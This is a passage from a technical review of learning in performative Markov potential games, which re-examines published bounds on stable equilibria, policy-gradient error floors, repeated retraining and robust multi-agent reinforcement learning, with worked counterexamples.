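$$\|r_{i,\sigma}-r_{i,\sigma'}\|_2\le\omega_r\|\sigma-\sigma'\|_2,\qquad \|P_\sigma-P_{\sigma'}\|_2\le\omega_p\|\sigma-\sigma'\|_2.$$

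The constants $\omega_r$ and $\omega_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. The norms treat each reward function, transition table or joint policy as one long list of numbers.

Under this assumption, a stable equilibrium always exists, although the published proof has a gap. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some joint policy maximises the potential of the environment it produces. The theorem requires the set of maximisers to be convex, which isn't always true. If (A,A) and (B,B) both give a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, both are maximisers, but the policies between them are worse. The argument works if each player instead responds with the policies that use only optimal actions in every state, given the others' policies and the current environment, because these policies form a convex set. The corrected proof doesn't need a potential,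 so stable equilibria exist in all performative Markov games that satisfy the sensitivity assumption.

### How far a stable equilibrium can be from Nash

To compare the two kinds of equilibrium, Sahitaj and colleagues bound how much the value of a fixed policy changes when the environment does. Let $e$ be the largest difference between its Q-values in the environments produced by $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$. The current reward changes by at most $\omega_r\|\sigma-\sigma'\|_2$. The probabilities of the $S$ possible next states change by at most $\sqrt S\,\omega_p\|\sigma-\sigma'\|_2$ in total, and each state is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Later differences contribute at most $\gamma e$. So

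$$e\le\Big(\omega_r+\frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt S}{1-\gamma}\Big)\|\sigma-\sigma'\|_2+\gamma e,$$

and solving for $e$ gives $e\le\delta\|\sigma-\sigma'\|_2$ with

$$\delta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\omega_r+\frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt S}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

They conclude that every stable equilibrium is a $\delta$-Nash equilibrium. A player gains nothing by deviating in the current environment, and the environment's reaction can add at most $\delta$ times the distance between the old and new policies. But the proof then drops this distance, which is valid only if it is at most 1. Two policies of one player can be as far as $\sqrt{2S}$ apart. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) uses this bound for the same norm.

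The missing factor matters even in a one-step game. Suppose road B gives no reward and road A gives a reward of $k$ times the probability with which the driver has been using it. Always taking B is stable, because A also gives no reward while nobody uses it. Switching completely to A would eventually give a reward of $k$, but $\delta$ is only $k/\sqrt2$, or about $0.71k$. The correct statement is that a stable equilibrium is a $\sqrt{2S}\,\delta$-Nash equilibrium.

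Halving the transition term in $\delta$ also gives a valid, tighter bound, because both sets of transition probabilities add up to 1 and so only differences between the values of states matter. The table shows the results for four states and $\omega_r=\omega_p=0.01$.

| $\gamma$ | Range of values | Published $\delta$ | With the factor $\sqrt{2S}$ | Also with the halved term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
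| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 199 | 563 | 283 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, the guarantee rules nothing out in any version, since no player can gain more than 100 anyway. At $\gamma=0.9$, it still allows a player to gain more than a quarter of the range by deviating. These are worst-case bounds, and the true gain may be much smaller. In the example of the road that wears out, the driver could gain 0.078, while $\delta$ is 0.57.

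### Why policy gradient keeps an error floor

In each round, the players deploy $\pi^{(t)}$, the environment reacts immediately, and each player updates its policy using its Q-values in the resulting environment. Sahitaj and colleagues measure progress by the performative regret, which is the Nash regret with each policy's gap measured in the environment that policy produces. If this regret is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one of the deployed policies is an $\varepsilon$-stable equilibrium.

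The potential argument now has two parts. Write $\Phi_t$ for the potential of the environment in round $t$. Then

$$\Phi_{t+1}(\pi^{(t+1)})-\Phi_t(\pi^{(t)})=\big[\Phi_t(\pi^{(t+1)})-\Phi_t(\pi^{(t)})\big]+\big[\Phi_{t+1}(\pi^{(t+1)})-\Phi_t(\pi^{(t+1)})\big].$$

The first bracket is the players' progress in the old environment. With a step size of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant, it is at least $\tfrac{\beta}{2}s^2$ for a step of length $s$. The second bracket is the environment's reaction, which can lower the potential by up to $Ls$, where $L$ is the potential's sensitivity. Once steps are shorter than $2L/\beta$, the reaction can outweigh the progress, so the potential is no longer guaranteed to rise.

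Sahitaj and colleagues analyse the update in which players follow their Q-values directly. For $n$ players, their bound has the usual term that falls as $1/\sqrt T$, plus

$$\frac{\sqrt{8\min(\kappa,S)^3nA}}{(1-\gamma)^5}\sqrt{\frac{W}{T}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a mismatch coefficient and $A$ counts actions. The paper defines $W$ in two ways. In the main theorem, $W=T(n+1)n^2S\delta$. The two factors of $T$ then cancel, leaving an error floor that more learning can't remove. The summary table and the theorem for sampled play omit the $T$ from $W$. The extra term would then vanish, and on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates would reach any accuracy.

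Only the version with $T$ follows from the proof. To remove the $T$, the appendix bounds the total length of all the policy changes by the distance between the first and last policies. This bound can fail, because players can change their policies back and forth many times and end with the policies they started with.

The resulting floor is very high. In the example above, with $\gamma=0.9$, two players with two actions each and $\kappa=1$, the formula gives a floor of 7.6 million, although values span a range of only 10. The algebra in the proof supports $(1-\gamma)^3$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^5$, but the floor would still be 76,000.

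Mandal, a co-author of the 2025 paper, gives a better bound for ordinary projected gradient with exact gradients. Its proof takes into account that the steps get shorter. After enough updates, the average gap is at most

$$8\sqrt{2Sn}\,C\,L,$$

where $C$ is a mismatch coefficient. This floor is proportional to the sensitivity instead of its square root, and it doesn't depend directly on the number of actions. Mandal assumes a value for $L$. It can be taken as $2n\delta$ if every potential is set to zero at the same reference policy, since the potential elsewhere is then a sum of $n$ value differences. In the example, this gives a floor of 243 with $C=1$, which is still useless. For a floor of 1, both sensitivities would have to be about 0.00004.

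### A game in which learning cycles

The floor reflects more than a weakness of the proofs. Suppose two players each choose between A and B in a one-step game, and have deployed A with probabilities $p$ and $q$. B always gives a reward of 1/2. A gives player 1 a reward of $1/2+k(q-1/2)$ and player 2 a reward of $1/2-k(p-1/2)$, where $0<k\le 1/2$. In any fixed environment, each player's reward depends only on its own action, so the game has a potential. But because the environment reacts, player 1 prefers A when player 2 has deployed it more than half the time, while player 2 prefers B when player 1 has deployed A more than half the time, as in matching pennies. The only stable equilibrium is $p=q=1/2$.

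Projected gradient with step size $\eta$ changes the probabilities by

$$p\leftarrow p+\tfrac{\eta k}{2}(q-\tfrac12),\qquad q\leftarrow q-\tfrac{\eta k}{2}(p-\tfrac12).$$

Until a probability reaches 0 or 1, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+(\eta k/2)^2$, so the players' strategies spiral outwards. They then keep circling along the edge, where, with small steps, the players' gap stays between about $0.16k$ and $0.33k$. The reward sensitivity $\omega_r$ equals $k$ in this game, so the remaining error is proportional to the sensitivity, as in Mandal's bound.

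Sahitaj and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for natural policy gradient. Their bound on the average gap is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde\kappa\,\big(\sqrt n/(1-\gamma)+M\delta\big)}{c\,(1-\gamma)^3\,T}},$$

where $\tilde\kappa$ and $M$ measure state coverage and $c$ is the smallest probability given to currently best actions. The effect of the environment's reaction would then fade with time. They also conclude that the final policies converge to an exact stable equilibrium if the stationary points are isolated.

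The cycling game contradicts that second conclusion. It has five isolated stationary points: the four deterministic joint policies and the equilibrium. The quantity

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

is smallest at the equilibrium, and every natural gradient update raises it unless the players are already there. They therefore move away from the only stable equilibrium, whatever the step size.

The error is in applying Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two policies by the square root of twice their Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof uses the divergence itself in place of its square root. For a divergence of 0.0001, this makes the bound on the distance, and therefore on the environment's reaction, a hundred times too small. With the correct inequality, the reaction can again outweigh the progress made by short steps, so the bound on the average gap is also unproven.

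Adding a log barrier helps in this game by pulling both players towards 1/2, and they converge if the steps are small enough. The general bound for the log barrier is less certain, because its proof contains the same mistake and also omits a factor of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ in the reaction term, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the barrier.

### Learning from sampled play

Without exact Q-values, the players deploy their policies for $K$ episodes and fit Q-values to the returns they observe, using the same regression as in ordinary Markov potential games. The regression adds a statistical error that Sahitaj and colleagues bound by

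$$\delta_{\mathrm{stat}}\lesssim\frac{S^2A^2}{(1-\gamma)^4K},$$

and this error adds a term of order

$$\frac{\sqrt A\,(\kappa^2n\,\delta_{\mathrm{stat}})^{1/3}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to the performative regret. The cube root again comes from balancing exploration against noise, so above the floor the total number of episodes still grows as $\varepsilon^{-5}$. Longer batches reduce the statistical error but leave the floor where it is.

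The environment also has to react immediately and then stay the same for the whole batch. If road wear or users' tastes change gradually, the batch mixes data from several environments. Rank and colleagues studied gradual reactions in 2024, but only for a single learner. Sahitaj and colleagues leave the sampled version of natural gradient to future work.

### Repeated retraining

Another approach solves a new optimisation problem after each deployment instead of taking one small gradient step. Sahitaj and colleagues adapt this approach from single-player learning to games in which actions do not affect the next state, though the transition probabilities may still depend on the deployed policies.

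Player $i$ chooses how often to take each action in each state, a table $\mu_i(s,a_i)$ called an occupancy measure, by solving

$$\max_{\mu_i}\;\langle\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i,\mu_i\rangle-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mu_i\|_2^2.$$

The gradient comes from the current policies in the current environment, and dividing $\mu_i(s,a_i)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the new policy. Since actions don't influence the state, state visits in a given environment are the same under every policy. The players can therefore solve their problems separately and get the same result as solving one joint problem.

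The penalty $\lambda$ limits how strongly the new policies respond to the old ones. If $\lambda$ is large enough, each round brings the policies closer to a fixed point by at least a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. This guarantee applies to the last iterate. In the cycling game, with $\lambda=k$, each round halves the distance to the equilibrium.

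But the penalty also moves the fixed point. Take the earlier two-player game in which (A,A) pays 1 and (B,B) pays 0.5. With $\lambda=2$, both players converge to choosing A with probability 0.6. Either could then gain 0.16 by always choosing A, even though nothing about this environment is performative. In general, the gap at the fixed point is at most

$$\frac{\kappa\lambda}{2\,\alpha_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2},$$

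where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest total in $\mu_i$ for any state.

The theorem needs a very large $\lambda$. One part of the requirement grows with the sensitivities, and another, which remains even when the environment doesn't react, grows with the smoothness constant $\beta$. For two players with two actions each, four equally visited states and $\gamma=0.9$, the general upper bound on $\beta$ gives a $\lambda$ on the order of $10^8$, ignoring constant factors. The gradient's entries are at most 100, so the players would choose their actions almost uniformly at random. The guarantee is useful only when $\beta$ is small, which means the players hardly affect one another within a given environment.

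### Experiments

Sahitaj and colleagues tested the gradient methods on two games, with 20 episodes per round and $\gamma=0.99$. The first is the distancing game with eight players, where an "influencer" takes over a player's choice of facility with probability $\alpha$. The influencer's decisions come from Q-values for a perturbed version of the game and depend on the deployed policies. The second is a stochastic congestion game in which rewards and transitions shift in proportion to the change in policy, with strength $\omega$. They averaged the results over ten random seeds for the first game and five for the second.

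Stronger reactions slowed learning in both games. In the distancing game with $\alpha=0.15$, the policies did not settle on one point and sometimes oscillated within a region. Natural gradient usually converged faster than policy gradient. Adding the log barrier reduced the number of rounds further, but in some cases it left a large gap, notably in the congestion game with $\omega=0.03$. Results also depended heavily on the step size. In the distancing game, policy gradient failed to converge within 30,000 rounds for some combinations of step size and $\alpha$.

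The oscillations are consistent with an error floor, but the experiments don't measure one. The plots show the distance from each policy to the average of the last ten policies in the same run, which can be small even when the policies are far from any stable equilibrium. The distancing game also has no exact potential even without the influencer, as the closed-loop test showed. In the congestion game, the formula for the shift divides $\omega$ by $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the environment can react much more strongly than $\omega$ alone suggests.

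### Stability on average

Mandal also considers a weaker goal that needs neither a potential nor a limit on sensitivity. The players use a version of multiplicative weights in which each player weights its Q-values by how often play visits the state. The output is a mixture of all the joint policies from $T$ rounds, so a shared signal has to pick the round to replay. The mixture is locally stable if no player could gain, to first order, by changing its action probabilities in the same way in every round. For any reaction, even an abrupt one, the local gap is at most

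$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A_{\max}}{2T}},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has. With four states, two actions per player and $\gamma=0.9$, about 14,000 updates bring this gap down to 1. In the cycling game, the players achieve this kind of stability while they circle, because the gains from favouring A in some rounds cancel the losses in others.

Even when play is locally stable, a player may be able to gain a lot by changing its policy. Mandal demonstrates this with a "survival chain" that the AI model Fable 5 generated. In one version, player 1 has to survive ten steps to reach a lasting reward. Player 2 makes action 1 safe at every step in half the rounds, and action 2 in the other half. The unsafe action fails with probability 0.2. If player 1 chooses at random, it survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and changing its choice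 at one step doesn't help on average. If it always chose action 1, it would survive every time in half the rounds and with probability $0.8^{10}$ in the rest, which averages to about 0.55. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would gain about 18.5 on a range of 100. The environment in this example never reacts, so the weakness lies in the definition of local stability.

For a single learner, Mandal also proves a lower bound for the stronger, global kind of stability and describes the resulting minimum gap as unavoidable. However, the theorem applies only to learners with a limited number of trajectories. With 20 actions and transition probabilities that can shift by 0.1 in total, the limit is 83 trajectories. A learner with more data could identify the one action whose outcome depends on the deployed policy, then alternate between policies to make the gap arbitrarily small. The bound therefore limits how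 fast a learner can become stable, but doesn't prove that a gap must always remain.

### Games that change on their own

An environment may also change for reasons unrelated to the players, such as the weather. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) analyses gradient play in a sequence of one-step potential games, with a new potential in each round. The earlier argument for exact gradients gives a similar result for Markov potential games, although this is a short calculation and not a published theorem. Suppose the potential changes by at most $v$ between rounds for any fixed joint policy. Each update raises the current potential by at least the squared gap divided by $16C^2S\beta$, and the change of environment then lowers it by at most $v$. If the potential's range is $\Delta_\Phi$, the average gap is at most

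$$4C\sqrt{S\beta\Big(\frac{\Delta_\Phi}{T}+v\Big)},$$

with each gap measured in the environment that the players used for the update. If the changes die out and their total is finite, the average gap tends to zero. If they continue at a constant rate, the bound has a floor of $4C\sqrt{S\beta v}$. In the two-player game, where $C$, $S$ and $\beta$ are all 1, changes of 0.0001 per round give a floor of 0.04. This floor grows with the square root of the change, whereas Mandal's floor grows in proportion to the sensitivity. A performative environment stops changing when the players do, but the weather doesn't.

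### Planning for the worst environment

Players who can't track a changing environment may prefer policies that work reasonably well in every plausible environment. In a distributionally robust Markov game, each player judges a joint policy by that player's worst-case value over a set of possible environments. The resulting game can lack a potential function even if the game has one in every environment in the set.

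Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and there are two possible environments. In the first, player 1 receives 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and player 2 receives one more than player 1. In the second, player 2 receives 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise, and player 1 receives one more than player 2. The players' interests coincide in either environment. But player 1's worst-case reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, while player 2's is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, so the robust game is matching pennies.

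The published guarantees for robust learning are for general Markov games and are limited by the difficulty of those games. According to *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards. The paper targets coarse correlated equilibria instead. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) finds robust Nash equilibria with an algorithm called DR-NVI, which improves on an earlier bound of $S^4(\prod_iA_i)^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples but needs a subroutine that computes Nash equilibria. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists another algorithm that needs $H^4S^3\prod_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For ten players with four actions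 each, the factor $\prod_iA_i^2$ is about $10^{12}$.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) proves that, for long-run average reward, a robust Nash equilibrium in stationary policies exists if play can get from any state to any other. Its first algorithm converges under additional assumptions about the game and again requires a way to compute equilibria of one-step games. The paper also shows that robust equilibria for discounted rewards approximate those for average reward when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

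A potential still exists if all the players share both the reward and the set of possible environments. They then have the same worst-case value, which serves as the potential, so turn-taking works as before. It could still need too many samples. In ordinary games, a learner can average over the other players' actions without seeing them. But if the uncertainty is separate for each joint action, the learner has to find the worst case for each joint action before averaging, so the number of samples may again grow with the product of the players' action counts.
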